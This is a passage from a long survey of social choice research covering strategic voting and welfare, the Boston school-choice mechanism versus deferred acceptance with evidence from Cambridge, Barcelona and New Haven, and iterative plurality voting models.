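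The gains also depend on the correlation that Lehtinen builds into people's preferences. Without it, strategic voting made almost no difference to average utility in the parliamentary simulations. He thinks some correlation is realistic, because some candidates are tolerable to many people while others have a narrower base. That is plausible, but he offers no measurements of how strong the correlation is. The correlation's effect also depends on which option people dislike. When Z was the unpopular second choice in these simulations, strategic voting helped much less, because Z went straight to the final vote and strategic voting in the first vote could not remove it.

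### Judging the results without comparing utilities

In Lehtinen's own simulations, strategic voting clearly lowered Condorcet efficiency under Borda, and he reports that it typically does so under plurality and approval as well. In the 29-voter example, strategic voting replaced the Condorcet winner with an option that 16 of the 29 liked less. Lehtinen accepts that strategic voting should be expected to look harmful on measures based only on rankings, because its benefit comes from giving weight to strong preferences.

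Lehtinen (2015), in *A welfarist critique of social choice theory*, argues that voting should be judged by the sum of utilities even though nobody can measure utilities reliably across people. A researcher can apply the same assumed utilities to every rule, so that the comparison doesn't favour any of them from the start. In his earlier papers, he stretched some voters' utility scales and shrank others', and still found strategic voting beneficial. He adds that a majority vote also compares people, since it weighs the number who gain against the number who lose.

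These arguments justify using utilities in a simulation, but they don't remove the value judgement. Lehtinen describes a case in which one voter values X at 2 while two others value Y at 0.5 and X at 0. X has the higher sum, 2 against 1.5 for Y, but he expects many people would choose Y. He answers that individual scales should not differ too much, because each person ought to count about equally. He acknowledges that this is an ethical position, and someone who rejects it has no reason to accept his conclusion.

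Lehtinen argues that asking people to rate the options would not reliably measure the intensity of their preferences either, because strategic voters would give their favourite the top rating and every other option the bottom one.

Someone who rejects adding up voters' utilities can still defend compromising under plurality. In the hundred-voter example, electing B instead of C gives 60 voters a result they prefer, improves the winner's average rank and leaves nobody with their last choice. Ianovski and colleagues, using ranks alone, also found a gain under plurality. This defence does not cover Lehtinen's results for Borda or other cases in which strong feelings override a majority.

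A stricter critic might refuse to weigh one person's gain against another's loss. Even electing B instead of C would then be neither better nor worse, because C's 40 supporters lose by it. Misreporting would count as an improvement only if it made somebody better off and nobody worse off. Dowding and van Hees cite a 1977 result by the political scientist Nicholas Miller that strategic voting by everybody can produce such an improvement over honest voting when a group votes proposals up or down one at a time.

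## The view that the harm falls on people who report honestly: the Boston school choice debate

Misreporting can raise a group's total welfare and still leave its honest members worse off. Some critics consider this the main problem with misreporting. They think a person should not get a worse result for reporting honestly, whether she does so out of principle or because she doesn't know how to do better.

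School admissions are a good test of this view. In many cities, families rank the public schools they want, and the district assigns seats by applying a fixed rule to these lists. Some families know far more than others about how the rule works. Each family gets its own result, whereas an election has one result for everyone, and a seat given to one child can't go to another.

### The Boston mechanism and deferred acceptance

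The debate is mainly about two rules for assigning children to schools. Both use priorities, which set the order in which each school admits applicants. Cities usually give priority to children who live nearby or have a sibling at the school, and break ties by lottery.

The Boston mechanism, also known as immediate acceptance, works in rounds:

1. Each school considers the children who listed it first and admits them in priority order until it runs out of seats or applicants. These admissions are final.
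2. Each school with seats left considers the unplaced children who listed it second, and admits them in the same way.
3. The rounds continue down the lists until every child has a seat or has no listed schools left.

Student-proposing deferred acceptance, which David Gale and Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1962, makes every admission provisional until the end:

1. Each child applies to the first school on their list. Each school holds on to the applicants with the highest priority, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
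2. Each rejected child applies to the next school on their list. The school compares the new applicants with those it already holds, and again keeps the ones with the highest priority.
3. When no school rejects anybody, the provisional places become final.

Under the Boston mechanism, a family that lists a school second loses its priority there to everyone who listed the school first. Under deferred acceptance it keeps that priority, so it can try for its favourite without risk. Deferred acceptance is therefore strategyproof for families.

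Suppose three families, the Moores, the Patels and the Reeds, apply to three schools with one seat each. All three families like North best, then Park, then Hill. The Moores already have a child at North, which gives them priority there. The Patels live next to Park and have priority there over the Reeds.

| Rule and lists | North | Park | Hill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, all honest | Moores | Patels | Reeds |
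| Boston, Reeds list Park first | Moores | Reeds | Patels |
| Boston, Reeds and Patels list Park first | Moores | Patels | Reeds |
| Deferred acceptance, all honest | Moores | Patels | Reeds |

By misreporting, the Reeds get a place at Park in the first round, before the Patels' priority there can count. The Patels get their last choice because they listed their true favourite first. The average rank of the assigned schools stays the same, so by that standard the misreport only moves a loss from one family to another.

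Most of the research compares the Boston mechanism with deferred acceptance, rather than strategic lists with honest lists under one rule. When all families rank the schools in the same order, as in this example, the two comparisons give the same result, because honest lists lead to the same assignment under both rules. When rankings differ, the comparisons can give different results. If the Reeds really liked Park best and listed it first, they would take the seat from the Patels under the Boston mechanism but not under deferred acceptance. Some of the harm to honest families therefore comes from the Boston mechanism itself and would remain if nobody misreported.

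### Why Boston changed its rule

Abdulkadiroğlu, Pathak and colleagues (2006), in *Changing the Boston School Choice Mechanism*, describe how Boston came to abandon the mechanism. The four economists also advised the district and argued for the change. The district's staff first invited them in October 2003, after a newspaper story about the mechanism's weaknesses. Some officials doubted that parents misreported their preferences. The economists asked which elementary school was the most popular, and the officials named the Lyndon. When the economists asked whether every nearby family listed it first, the officials said of course not, because you can't get into the Lyndon without priority.

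The district's guide told parents who wanted a better chance of getting their "first choice" to "consider choosing less popular schools". A parents' group in the west of the city advised members to rank a less popular school first, or to gamble on a popular one and rank a safe school second.

That advice points to a mistake that researchers can detect without knowing what a family wants. If more children list a school first than it has seats, it fills up in the first round, so listing it second wastes a place on the list. The Lyndon had 50 seats. In 2001–02, 151 children listed it first and only 45 listed it second, which suggests that many local parents understood this. Parents applying to citywide schools seemed to understand it less well. The Timilty middle school had 263 seats, and 618 children listed it first, but another 536 listed it second and had no chance of getting in.

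Of the 15,135 students whom Abdulkadiroğlu and colleagues studied, 2,910 listed two such oversubscribed schools as their top two choices. Of these, 782 got no place at any school they had listed. Only 63 of those 782 would have got a place at one of their listed schools if they had deleted their second choice. That is 0.4 per cent of all the students, which is a small number to justify changing a city's admissions system. But it is a lower bound, since it covers only one kind of mistake and one way of correcting it. It leaves out, for example, families that should have put a safer school first.

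The superintendent, Thomas Payzant, told the school committee in May 2005 that the most compelling reason for a new rule was that it would let families list their true choices without hurting their chances of a place. He added that a strategyproof rule "levels the playing field", because it reduces the harm to parents who strategise badly or not at all. His staff also argued that the rule would let them give parents simple advice and would make the lists a reliable guide to which schools families wanted. The committee voted for deferred acceptance in July 2005.

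The district had also considered top trading cycles, another strategyproof rule, which in effect lets children swap priorities when each prefers the school where the other has priority. A community task force had initially recommended it. Payzant was uneasy about it because one could argue that a family shouldn't be able to trade away a priority it held only because of a sibling.

### What Pathak and Sönmez proved

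Two of the advisers, Pathak and Sönmez (2008), later examined the playing-field argument with a formal model in *Leveling the Playing Field*. They divide families into sincere ones, who always list schools honestly, and sophisticated ones, who choose the best list given what everyone else does. Each school ranks all the children without ties. The sophisticated families know these rankings and one another's preferences, and their lists form an equilibrium.

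Their central theorem shows that the equilibrium assignments under the Boston mechanism are exactly the stable assignments under an altered set of priorities. An assignment is stable if no child prefers another school that has an empty seat or has admitted a child with lower priority. The altered priorities at each school place all the sophisticated children and the sincere children who list it first at the top, followed by the sincere children who list it second, then those who list it third, and so on. Within each group, children keep their true priority order. In the example, the Patels list Park second, so they fall below the Reeds there.

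It follows that every sophisticated family does at least as well under the Boston mechanism as under deferred acceptance, provided the sophisticated families reach the equilibrium that suits them best. But two sophisticated families who each have priority at the school the other prefers may both rank their own priority school first and end up with their second choices. Such cases seem to be rare. When Pathak and Sönmez randomly designated between 20 and 80 per cent of applicants as sincere, using Boston data on grades with about 3,000 students, the choice of equilibrium affected fewer than one student on average.

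The theorem still allows a sincere family to gain at the expense of another sincere family, if it ranks first a school that the other ranks second. Sophisticated families have an advantage in this model only when some other families are not sophisticated. Ergin and Sönmez had earlier proved that if all families are sophisticated, no equilibrium under the Boston mechanism gives any of them a better school than deferred acceptance would.

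Pathak and Sönmez also show that a sincere family that becomes sophisticated does at least as well as before, while no other sophisticated family gains and some may lose. They suggest that the advantage sophisticated families have under the Boston mechanism may explain why some parents opposed the change. The leader of the west Boston parents' group, which had about 180 members, told a public hearing: "Don't change the algorithm, but give us more resources".

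### How strategic lists can help every family

The case against the Boston mechanism weakened when economists questioned two of its assumptions. Real districts use only a few priority classes, so lotteries decide many places, and families don't know exactly what everyone else wants. Under these conditions, a strategic list can reveal how strong a family's preferences are, much as strategic votes do for voters in Lehtinen's elections.

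In another version of the three-family example, no family has priority at any school. All three still rank North first, Park second and Hill last, and value North at 1 and Hill at 0. The Reeds value Park at 0.8, while the Moores and the Patels value it at 0.2. If all three list the schools honestly, each family has a one-in-three chance of each school under either rule, which is worth 0.6 to the Reeds and 0.4 to each of the others.

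Under the Boston mechanism, the Reeds do better by listing Park first. No other family lists it first, so they are certain to get it. The Moores and the Patels then each have a one-in-two chance of North instead of one in three, and whichever family loses the lottery gets Hill.

| Family | Value of Park | Expected value, all honest | Expected value, Reeds list Park first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reeds | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
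| Moores | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Patels | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

One misreport has made everybody better off in expectation, including the two honest families. No family could gain by changing its list, so this is also an equilibrium. Deferred acceptance cannot produce this result. If a single lottery set the order at every school, listing Park first would raise the Reeds' chance of Park to two in three, but they would give up their chance of North and still have a one-in-three chance of Hill. That is worth only about 0.53 to them, so they would do better by listing the schools honestly.

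Abdulkadiroğlu, Che and Yasuda (2011) and Antonio Miralles proved versions of this result in which each family knows only the distribution of other families' valuations. According to Troyan's (2012) summary of their work in *Comparing school choice mechanisms by interim and ex-ante welfare*, no family expects to do worse under the Boston mechanism than under deferred acceptance if all families rank the schools in the same order and schools have no priorities. This holds in any equilibrium where families with the same valuations behave alike.

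In this setting, deferred acceptance gives all families the same chance of getting into any given school. Under the Boston mechanism, a family could get those same chances by picking its list at random, in the proportions that families use on average. Since it can instead choose the list that suits it best, it must do at least as well as under deferred acceptance.

Miralles Asensio (2009), in *School Choice*, reports that the efficiency gain also appears in simulations of more realistic cases. He also proposes a small change to the Boston mechanism that, in the simulations, protects naive families and keeps most of the gain. If that held up in practice, a district could reduce the harm to honest families without losing the information in strategic lists.

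### What happens when schools have priorities

Troyan objects that the guarantee no longer holds for every family once schools give some students priority. Under the Boston mechanism, a family with priority at a middling school risks losing its place there if it ranks a better school first, so it may have to settle for the middling one.

One of his examples fits the same three families. The Patels again have priority at Park, and the other schools have no priorities. Each family has a 10 per cent chance of being keen on Park and valuing it at 0.85. Otherwise, it values Park at 0.2. Each family knows its own valuation but not the others'. In equilibrium, keen families list Park first and the rest list North first.

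Suppose the Patels are keen. Listing Park first gets them a certain 0.85. If they list North first instead, three things can happen:

- with probability 0.81, both rivals also list North first, and the Patels get North a third of the time and Park otherwise, worth 0.9 on average;
- with probability 0.18, one rival lists Park first and takes it, leaving the Patels with an even chance of North or Hill, worth 0.5;
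- with probability 0.01, both rivals list Park first and the Patels get North, worth 1.

The gamble has an expected value of 0.829, so the Patels list Park, the safe choice. If everyone listed the schools honestly, the Patels would expect 0.9, because they could try for North and still fall back on Park. So the possibility that other families will misreport can leave even a fully strategic family worse off.

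Troyan proves that preferences of this kind exist whenever some child has guaranteed admission at one school but not at another, a condition he expects many real districts to meet. He then partly defends the Boston mechanism by judging welfare before families know their own priorities and valuations. At that stage, if all families rank the schools alike, each expects to do at least as well under the Boston mechanism as under any strategyproof rule that distinguishes applicants only by their lists and priorities.

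A school board planning many years ahead might reasonably take that view, but a family that already knows where it lives would find it less persuasive. The theorem also assumes that every family strategises in equilibrium, so its guarantee does not extend to families that report honestly.

Theory alone does not settle who gains when sincere and sophisticated families compete under coarse priorities. In *Playing on a Level Field*, Babaioff, Gonczarowski and Romm (2020) studied large random markets of this kind and found that many families of both types prefer the Boston mechanism and many of both types prefer deferred acceptance. Some groups benefit from being sincere if others know that they are, possibly because rivals avoid a school when they expect the families who like it most to list it first regardless of their chances.

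### Estimates from Cambridge and Barcelona

These effects are difficult to measure because researchers see families' lists but not their true preferences. Researchers usually make an assumption about how families choose their lists, infer the preferences that would explain them, and then simulate a different rule. Many studies express the result as a distance, based on how much farther families will travel for a school they prefer.

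In *Demand Analysis Using Strategic Reports*, Agarwal and Somaini (2018) estimated families' true preferences from the lists they submitted for elementary schools in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which used a version of the Boston mechanism. They first checked whether families were reporting strategically. Children had priority at their two closest schools, so families on either side of a boundary could have similar tastes but different priorities. The lists changed abruptly at these boundaries, which honest lists should not do unless families had chosen their homes with the priorities in mind. Agarwal and Somaini estimated that 83 per cent of children got the school they had listed first, but only 72 per cent got their true favourite.

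When the researchers assumed that all families strategised optimally, the average child preferred the Cambridge assignment to deferred acceptance by the equivalent of 0.08 miles (about 130 metres). The advantage fell to about 0.03 miles, too small to distinguish from zero, when they assumed that families relied on the previous year's admission chances. When they treated every list as honest, deferred acceptance did better by about 0.07 miles.

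They also estimated a model in which some families are honest and the rest are fully strategic, much as Pathak and Sönmez had assumed. They estimated that about a third of the families were honest. Surprisingly, these families also gained on average under the Cambridge rule, by 0.024 miles (about 40 metres), while strategic families gained 0.094 miles.

Honest families had a better chance at the most popular schools because some strategic families avoided them. About a third of the strategic families whose favourite was Graham & Parks, the most sought-after school, did not list it first, which left more places for those who did. Honest children got their favourite school slightly more often than strategic children (78.4 per cent against 76.2), but got their second choice much less often (6.5 per cent against 12.3). Among families who did not qualify for subsidised school lunches, about 17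 per cent of honest children got no place in the main round, compared with 6 per cent of strategic children.

*Structural Estimation of a Model of School Choices* (Calsamiglia, Fu and Güell, 2018) estimated a larger benefit from the Boston mechanism in Barcelona. Its model also includes honest and strategic families, and Agarwal and Somaini note that it classed over 94 per cent of households as strategic. Switching to deferred acceptance would have lowered average welfare by 1,020 euros, while switching to top trading cycles would have raised it by 460 euros. Calsamiglia and colleagues report in the published version that deferred acceptance would have created more losers than winners.

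The Barcelona result shows that strategyproof rules can differ in their effects on welfare. Top trading cycles is also strategyproof, so a district there could have used it to protect honest families and raise average welfare at the same time. Deferred acceptance does worse partly because it enforces priorities strictly, even when two families would both prefer to swap places.

### Why mistaken beliefs reverse the result

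Both studies depend on strategic families having a reasonable idea of their chances of admission. Kapor, Neilson and Zimmerman (2020) tested this in *Heterogeneous Beliefs and School Choice Mechanisms* by surveying 417 households choosing high schools in New Haven, Connecticut, in 2015 and 2017, and linking the answers to the district's records. New Haven used the Boston mechanism in 2017 and a very similar rule in 2015.

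The families strategised, but badly. About 32 per cent put a school other than their favourite first. When asked to estimate their chances of getting in with hypothetical lists, families were off by an average of 37 percentage points. They also did worse than random guessing on questions about how the rule worked, and underestimated how much listing a school lower reduced their chances.

Their lists followed these beliefs. Among families with the same true chances, the most optimistic quarter were 17 percentage points more likely than the least optimistic quarter to list their favourite first. True chances made no detectable difference among families with the same beliefs.

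| City | Assumption about families | Effect of switching to deferred acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge | All strategise optimally | Loss of 0.08 miles |
| Cambridge | All lists are honest | Gain of 0.07 miles |
| Barcelona | Most strategise, the rest are honest | Loss of 1,020 euros |
| New Haven | All strategise with accurate beliefs | Loss of 1.8 miles |
| New Haven | All strategise with the beliefs in the survey | Gain of 3.9 miles |

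The two New Haven estimates differ by 5.7 miles and have opposite signs. To see how this can happen, suppose a family values its favourite school at 1, a safer school at 0.5 and its neighbourhood school at 0. The first two schools will fill up in the first round, and the safer one is certain to admit the child if listed first. The family has a 70 per cent chance at its favourite but believes the chance is 33 per cent, so it lists the safer school first and gets 0.5 instead of an expected 0.7.

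An analyst who assumes that the family knew its chances will conclude that it values the safer school at 0.7 or more, since otherwise it would have listed its favourite first. The analyst then treats a harmful mistake as a sensible choice, and the Boston mechanism appears to have given the family what it wanted. Under deferred acceptance, the family could have listed its favourite first without lowering its chance of a seat at the safer school, even if it had misjudged its odds.

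Strategic lists in New Haven carried some information about how strongly families preferred one school to another. Families with only a weak preference for their favourite were 58 per cent more likely to list another school first, as the defenders of the Boston mechanism would predict. But the harm from mistakes outweighed the benefit of that information. The 3.9 miles amounted to 27 per cent of families' average gain from having a choice of school at all, and the conclusion held when Kapor and colleagues also allowed for various kinds of mistaken lists under deferred acceptance.

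This weakens the evidence from Cambridge and Barcelona, where the researchers had no survey of beliefs. In Cambridge, 97 per cent of lists were consistent with optimal strategising, but Agarwal and Somaini show that some set of preferences can explain almost any list, so this figure offers little reassurance. The Cambridge result may still be right, because families there may have been better informed than those in New Haven.

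If mistaken beliefs are the problem, a district could try to correct them instead of changing the rule. Kapor and colleagues estimate that perfectly accurate beliefs would have raised welfare in New Haven by the equivalent of 4.5 miles under the existing rule, slightly more than switching to deferred acceptance would. But families who used the district's information did not have more accurate beliefs, so nobody has shown how to achieve this.

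Arteaga, Kapor and colleagues found in *Smart Matching Platforms and Heterogeneous Beliefs in Centralized School Choice* that families' beliefs about admission chances affect where children end up even under strategyproof rules such as deferred acceptance, because they shape how families search for schools. A family that wrongly thinks its child is sure of a place may stop looking too soon. Live feedback on admission chances helped applicants search more effectively.

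### Total welfare and fairness between families

Misreporting can raise the group's total while making an honest family worse off, as a small change to the example without priorities shows. Suppose the Patels also value Park at 0.8, but always list the schools honestly. If everyone is honest, the Reeds and the Patels each expect 0.6 and the Moores expect 0.4, a total of 1.6. If the Reeds instead list Park first, they get 0.8 and the other two families expect 0.5 each, which raises the total to 1.8 but leaves the Patels 0.1 worse off.

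The Patels were right to report honestly. If they had listed Park first too, they would have had an even chance of Park or Hill, worth only 0.4. Teaching them to strategise would not have recovered what they lost through the Reeds' misreport.

In Cambridge, honest families did better on average under the manipulable rule than under deferred acceptance, so anyone concerned only with how well those families do should want to keep it. But strategic families gained about four times as much, and honest children were more likely to lose a preferred school to a child with lower priority there. Among children who did not qualify for subsidised lunches, this happened to about 8 per cent of honest children and under 3 per cent of strategic children. Someone who thinks that skill at filling in a form should not affect a child's school will see that gap as unfair even if both groups gain.

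New Haven presents no such conflict. Deferred acceptance would have raised average welfare there, and poorer families would have gained the most.

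## Whether repeated vote changes lead to the Condorcet winner

Families in New Haven submitted their school lists without seeing anyone else's, and many misjudged their chances. Other groups let people see the current result and change their reports, which removes some of the guesswork. Researchers call this iterative voting. *Restricted Manipulation in Iterative Voting* (Grandi, Loreggia and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Doodle, a scheduling website where people mark the times that suit them and can revise their answers later. In models of iterative voting, groups settle on the Condorcet winner more often than under honest plurality voting, but mainly when the Condorcet winner is already close to the lead.

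### One change at a time

Meir, Polukarov and colleagues (2010) introduced the standard model in *Convergence to Equilibria in Plurality Voting*. In the version that most later work uses, everyone starts with a sincere plurality vote, and then voters may switch one at a time. A voter switches only if doing so would elect an option she prefers to the current winner. If she could elect several, she chooses her favorite among them. The process stops at an equilibrium, when no single voter can gain by switching. Voters see the current totals but don't know one another's preferences, and they don't plan ahead.

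An option is a potential winner for a voter if it would win with her vote. Not counting her vote, the option must have as many votes as the leader, or one fewer if it would win a tie with the leader.

Under these rules, voters in a plurality election always stop switching eventually. Suppose a voter switches from X to Y, making Y the winner in place of Z. X was behind Z even with her vote. Now X has one vote fewer, while Y and Z both have at least as many as Z had before. One new supporter would only return X to its old total, which was too low to win, so nobody switches back to it. From a sincere start, the set of potential winners only shrinks, and each switch moves a voter to an option she likes less. With three options, nobody can switch more than twice, so a hundred voters must stop within 200 switches.

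The guarantee depends on voters moving one at a time. In an example from Meir and colleagues, one option has two fixed votes, and the two remaining voters both like it least. Each of these voters has the other's favourite as her second choice. If both switch from their favourite to their second choice at the same time, the totals stay the same, and they can keep swapping forever.

Most other rules are not guaranteed to settle. Under Borda, a voter can push the leader down as well as push a rival up, so an option that has fallen behind can come back. *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting* (Kavner and Xia, 2024) reports that, among rules that give fixed points for each rank, only plurality and veto are sure to settle. Under veto, each voter rejects one option, and the option with the fewest rejections wins. The paper also reports that repeated vote changes under plurality raise average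 welfare, despite poor worst cases. Endless loops seem to be rare in practice, though. *Acyclic Games and Iterative Voting* (2016) notes that simulations almost always settle, even under rules without a guarantee.

### A runoff between the front-runners

Once only two options can still win, the one that more voters prefer will win. Mousseau, Surugue and colleagues use this observation in most of their results in *On Iterative Voting Outcomes in Plurality Elections*. Voters who already support one of the two options don't switch, because each is voting for the one she prefers. The other voters can affect the result only by switching to one of the two. Whenever one of them prefers the trailing option, she can switch to it and put it ahead. The lead alternates until none of the remaining voters prefers the trailing option, which is then the one that fewer voters prefer overall.

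A small change to the hundred-voter example shows how this affects the Condorcet winner. Suppose two of C's 40 supporters had instead ranked A first, B second and C third, so that the honest totals are 37 for A, 25 for B and 38 for C. Suppose also that ties go to the option earlier in the alphabet. One of B's supporters can then elect A, her second choice, by switching her vote to A. A and C have 38 votes each, A wins the tie, and no voter can get a better result by changing their vote.

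The group has replaced the Condorcet loser with A, which beats it by 62 to 38. B would beat A by 63 to 37, but B could not win because it started 13 votes behind the leader.

### Simulations with restricted moves

Grandi and colleagues prevented endless loops by limiting what a voter may do to her ballot. They studied two simple moves in detail:

- She moves her true second choice to the top, unless the current winner is already her first or second choice. She needs to know only who is winning.
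- She looks at the options above the current winner on her ballot, and picks out those that would win if she moved them to the top. She then moves up the one she truly likes best.

Each voter can make the change in the first bullet only once, so that process must end. The process in the second bullet always ends under scoring rules because it doesn't change the current winner's points. Any new winner must therefore have more points than the previous one, or the same number and a better place in the tie-breaking order, and this can't continue indefinitely.

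The researchers generated 10,000 random elections, each with a Condorcet winner, five candidates and 20 to 100 voters. Each voter was equally likely to have any ranking of the candidates. When several voters wanted to change their votes, the one who had been waiting longest went first. The table shows how these changes affected Condorcet efficiency, compared with honest voting under the same rule.

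| Rule | Raising the second choice | Raising the best achievable option |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | Clear rise | Clear rise |
| Instant-runoff | Rise | Rise to above 95 per cent |
| Approving exactly two or three options | No change | Rise |
| Veto | No change | No change |
| Borda | No clear rise | No clear rise |

Some of the exceptions follow from how the rules count votes. If everybody approves exactly two options, swapping the top two on a ballot changes nothing. Under veto, only the last place matters, and neither move alters it. Instant-runoff did best overall, but it already elected the Condorcet winner very often when everyone voted honestly.

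Unusually, voters who raise their second choice do so whether or not it changes the result. In the hundred-voter example under plurality, the winner therefore depends on the order in which voters take turns. If A's supporters go first, they move to B one after another until B overtakes C and wins. If they alternate with B's supporters, the switches cancel out and C still wins.

The simulated elections also favour iteration because their electorates are more evenly divided than most real ones. With 50 voters choosing at random among five candidates, each candidate gets about ten first choices, so the leaders are often within a vote or two of each other.

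### Gains and losses for the Condorcet winner

Even in a close contest, vote changes can eliminate the Condorcet winner. Mousseau and colleagues give an example with three voters, relabelled here. The first ranks D over E over F, the second E over F over D, and the third F over E over D. E is the Condorcet winner because it beats both other options head to head, but each option gets one honest vote and D wins the tie by alphabetical order. If F's supporter moves first, she switches to E, and E wins. If E's supporter moves first, she switches to F, her second choice, and F wins while E is left with no votes.

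Mousseau and colleagues nevertheless prove that iteration raises plurality's Condorcet efficiency overall, provided there are sufficiently more voters than candidates. They weight all possible sequences of switches equally and use two random models. In the first, each voter is equally likely to hold any ranking. In the calculations for the second, every way of dividing the first-choice votes among the candidates is equally likely.

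The proof compares the cases where repeated vote changes help the Condorcet winner with the cases where they hurt her. A Condorcet winner who leads the honest vote can permanently lose that lead only if at least four candidates start as potential winners. One who is narrowly behind gains the lead whenever she is one of exactly two potential winners. The paper's formulas give the following counts for 50 voters and four candidates.

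| Potential winners at the start | Ways of dividing 50 votes |
|---|---|
| One | 20,825 |
| Two | 2,450 |
| Three | 147 |
| Four | 4 |

If all these divisions are equally likely, the Condorcet winner is the trailing candidate in roughly a quarter of the two-way contests, or about 600 divisions. Losses can occur in only four divisions. Four-way near-ties are much rarer than two-way ones, so the result doesn't depend on anybody intending to help the Condorcet winner.

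### When the order of moves decides the winner

In a five-voter election from the same paper, again relabelled, any of the four candidates can win. Ties go to the candidate earlier in the alphabet.

| Voter | True ranking |
|---|---|
| 1 | K, M, N, L |
| 2 | L, K, M, N |
| 3 | M, L, K, N |
| 4 | N, L, K, M |
| 5 | N, M, K, L |

N wins the honest vote with two votes to one for each of the others. Every sequence below ends in an equilibrium.

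| Switches, in order | Final winner |
|---|---|
| Voter 2 to K | K |
| Voter 3 to L, voter 5 to K, voter 4 to L | L |
| Voter 1 to M, voter 4 to L, voter 5 to M | M |
| Voter 3 to L, voter 1 to N | N |

None of the four is a Condorcet winner here, because L beats K, K beats M, M beats L, and N beats only L. The first mover alone doesn't determine the winner, since either L or N can win after voter 3 moves first. But whoever controls the full order of turns in such a group could choose the result, much like the moderator who chose the order of votes in the example at the start.

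Such cases are rare, however. With three candidates, at most two can ever win. Mousseau and colleagues also generated 1,000 random elections for each combination of three to five candidates and 5 to 15 voters, leaving out those in which nobody wanted to change their vote. In most of these elections, every sequence of vote changes elected the same candidate. About a fifth had two possible winners, and very few had more.

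### Why the process rarely starts in large groups

The process starts only if at least one voter is pivotal, and in a large group that seldom happens. Mousseau and colleagues show that the share of random elections in which nobody can gain by switching tends to one as the number of voters grows. If every division of the votes is equally likely, then with n voters and m candidates that share is at least

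n(n − 1) / [(n + m − 1)(n + m − 2)].

With three candidates this comes to 68 per cent for 10 voters, 82 per cent for 20 and 96 per cent for 100. If voters instead pick their rankings at random, near-ties are more common. The corresponding figure for three candidates then passes 50 per cent only at 137 voters. (That is an estimate rather than a strict bound, because the derivation uses a normal approximation and wrongly sets its error term to zero.)

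Iteration helps on average, but with 100 voters and three candidates it can change at most 4 per cent of elections if all divisions of the votes are equally likely, and the share keeps falling as the group grows. This greatly limits the practical importance of the theorem about Condorcet efficiency. *Cycles in synchronous iterative voting* (Kloeckner, 2020) makes a related criticism of research that finds the equilibria of this process very good. A candidate who starts two or more votes behind the leader never gains a vote, so the final result can't be far from the result of honest voting.

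In the original hundred-voter example, A trails C by five votes and B trails by 15, so nobody switches and C, the Condorcet loser, wins. This contradicts Mousseau and colleagues, who write that a Condorcet loser can never win under iterative voting. They reason that the last two potential winners are in effect in a head-to-head contest, which a Condorcet loser would lose. But C is the only potential winner here, so no such contest takes place. Their statement can be relied on only for elections in which at least one rival to the leader is also a potential winner at the start.

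### Voters who allow for errors in the polls

Real voters often desert a weak candidate even though they can't be sure that one vote will matter. *A Local-Dominance Theory of Voting Equilibria* (Meir, Lev and Rosenschein, 2014) explains this by assuming that voters don't fully trust the totals they see. In the paper's example, A has 45 votes, B has 40 and C has 15. Under the standard model, a supporter of C whose second choice is B never switches, because B is five votes behind and one vote can't close the gap. If she thinks the totals could be off by ten, she has good reason to vote for B, since that might decide the election and a vote for C can't.

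The model needs no probabilities. Each voter considers every set of totals that differs from the poll by at most r votes, where r measures her uncertainty. She changes her vote if another vote would never give her a worse result in those cases and would give her a better one in at least one of them. This rule is called local dominance. In practice she only has to check which options are close enough to the leader to have a chance. If her current choice isn't among them and the race between those options seems open, she votes for the one she likes best among them. If all voters start out sincere, have the same r and move one at a time, they always reach a point where nobody changes her vote.

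Applied to the hundred-voter example, the model gives three possible situations.

| Votes by which the poll might be wrong | What B's supporters do | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | Stay, because only C seems able to win | C |
| 4 to 14 | Switch to A, which seems able to catch C | A |
| 15 or more | Stay, because B seems to have a chance | C |

A moderate amount of doubt therefore keeps the Condorcet loser from winning. Nobody thinks switching is worthwhile if there is too little doubt, or necessary if there is too much. B doesn't win at any level of doubt, because it starts in third place, so A's supporters never see voting for B as more worthwhile than voting for A.

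Meir and colleagues tested the model on 21,600 artificial elections, using six ways of generating preferences, with 10, 20 or 50 voters and three to eight candidates. The Condorcet winner won more often when there was more strategic voting. The winner's average rank also generally improved, and the results were usually best at the level of uncertainty that produced the most switching. Mixing voters with different levels of uncertainty made little difference. There were some exceptions; for example, when voters fell into a few large blocs with similar preferences, strategic voting did not generally bring the result closer to Borda's.

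They also used real preferences, including three data sets from German election surveys of 1969, 1972 and 1976, each scaled to 100 voters and three parties. Nearly all supporters of the third party deserted it. The winner stayed the same in two of the three cases, and in the other the Condorcet winner replaced the plurality winner for any r between 1 and 30. Most of the 225 further sets of real rankings had a clear winner and few or no strategic moves. When the winner changed, the new winner was usually the Condorcet winner.

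These results are more relevant to large groups than those of the standard model, because voters don't have to be exactly pivotal before they act. They also suggest that the hundred-voter example is unusually unfavourable to iteration, since its Condorcet winner comes last in first choices. The model's voters are hypothetical, though, and tests on human subjects were left to later work.

### Everybody responding to the same poll

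Before a real election, many voters read the same poll and reconsider at the same time. *Plurality Voting under Uncertainty* (2014) extends local dominance to this case for electorates so large that a single vote has negligible weight. Voters still always stop changing their votes eventually. If they all start out sincere and are equally uncertain, they only compromise, and the set of options that seem able to win never grows.

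Weigel, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Trembling toward Duverger*, reach a sharper result for groups of any fixed size. In their model, each voter allows for a tiny chance that any other person will vote differently from the poll. A vote is then most likely to matter by deciding the race between the two leaders, unless a third candidate is very close behind. If everyone first votes sincerely and the runner-up leads all lower candidates by at least four votes, then after one round of changes every voter votes for whichever of the two leaders she prefers, and nobody wants to change again.

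In the hundred-voter example, A leads B by ten votes in the first poll, so B's supporters all move to A. A then wins, as it would have in an honest runoff between the two poll leaders.

A closer race can end differently. Suppose nine voters have the same three rankings as the hundred voters, but four favour A, three favour B and two favour C. B is again the Condorcet winner. In Weigel and colleagues' version, B's supporters like A almost as much as B, and C's supporters like B almost as much as C. After the first poll, B's supporters move to A because they fear C will win, while C's supporters move to B. The next poll shows seven votes for A, two for B and none for C. Since C now has no votes, B's supporters return to B, who wins by five votes to four.

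Near-ties can also prevent the process from settling. Weigel and colleagues construct a six-voter election in which A and B keep taking the lead from each other, and larger elections in which the polls repeat only after a long series of different totals. But such loops require the second and third candidates to be nearly tied in the first poll. If voters' preferences are random, the chance of such a near-tie shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of voters.

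## How bad strategic equilibria can be for welfare

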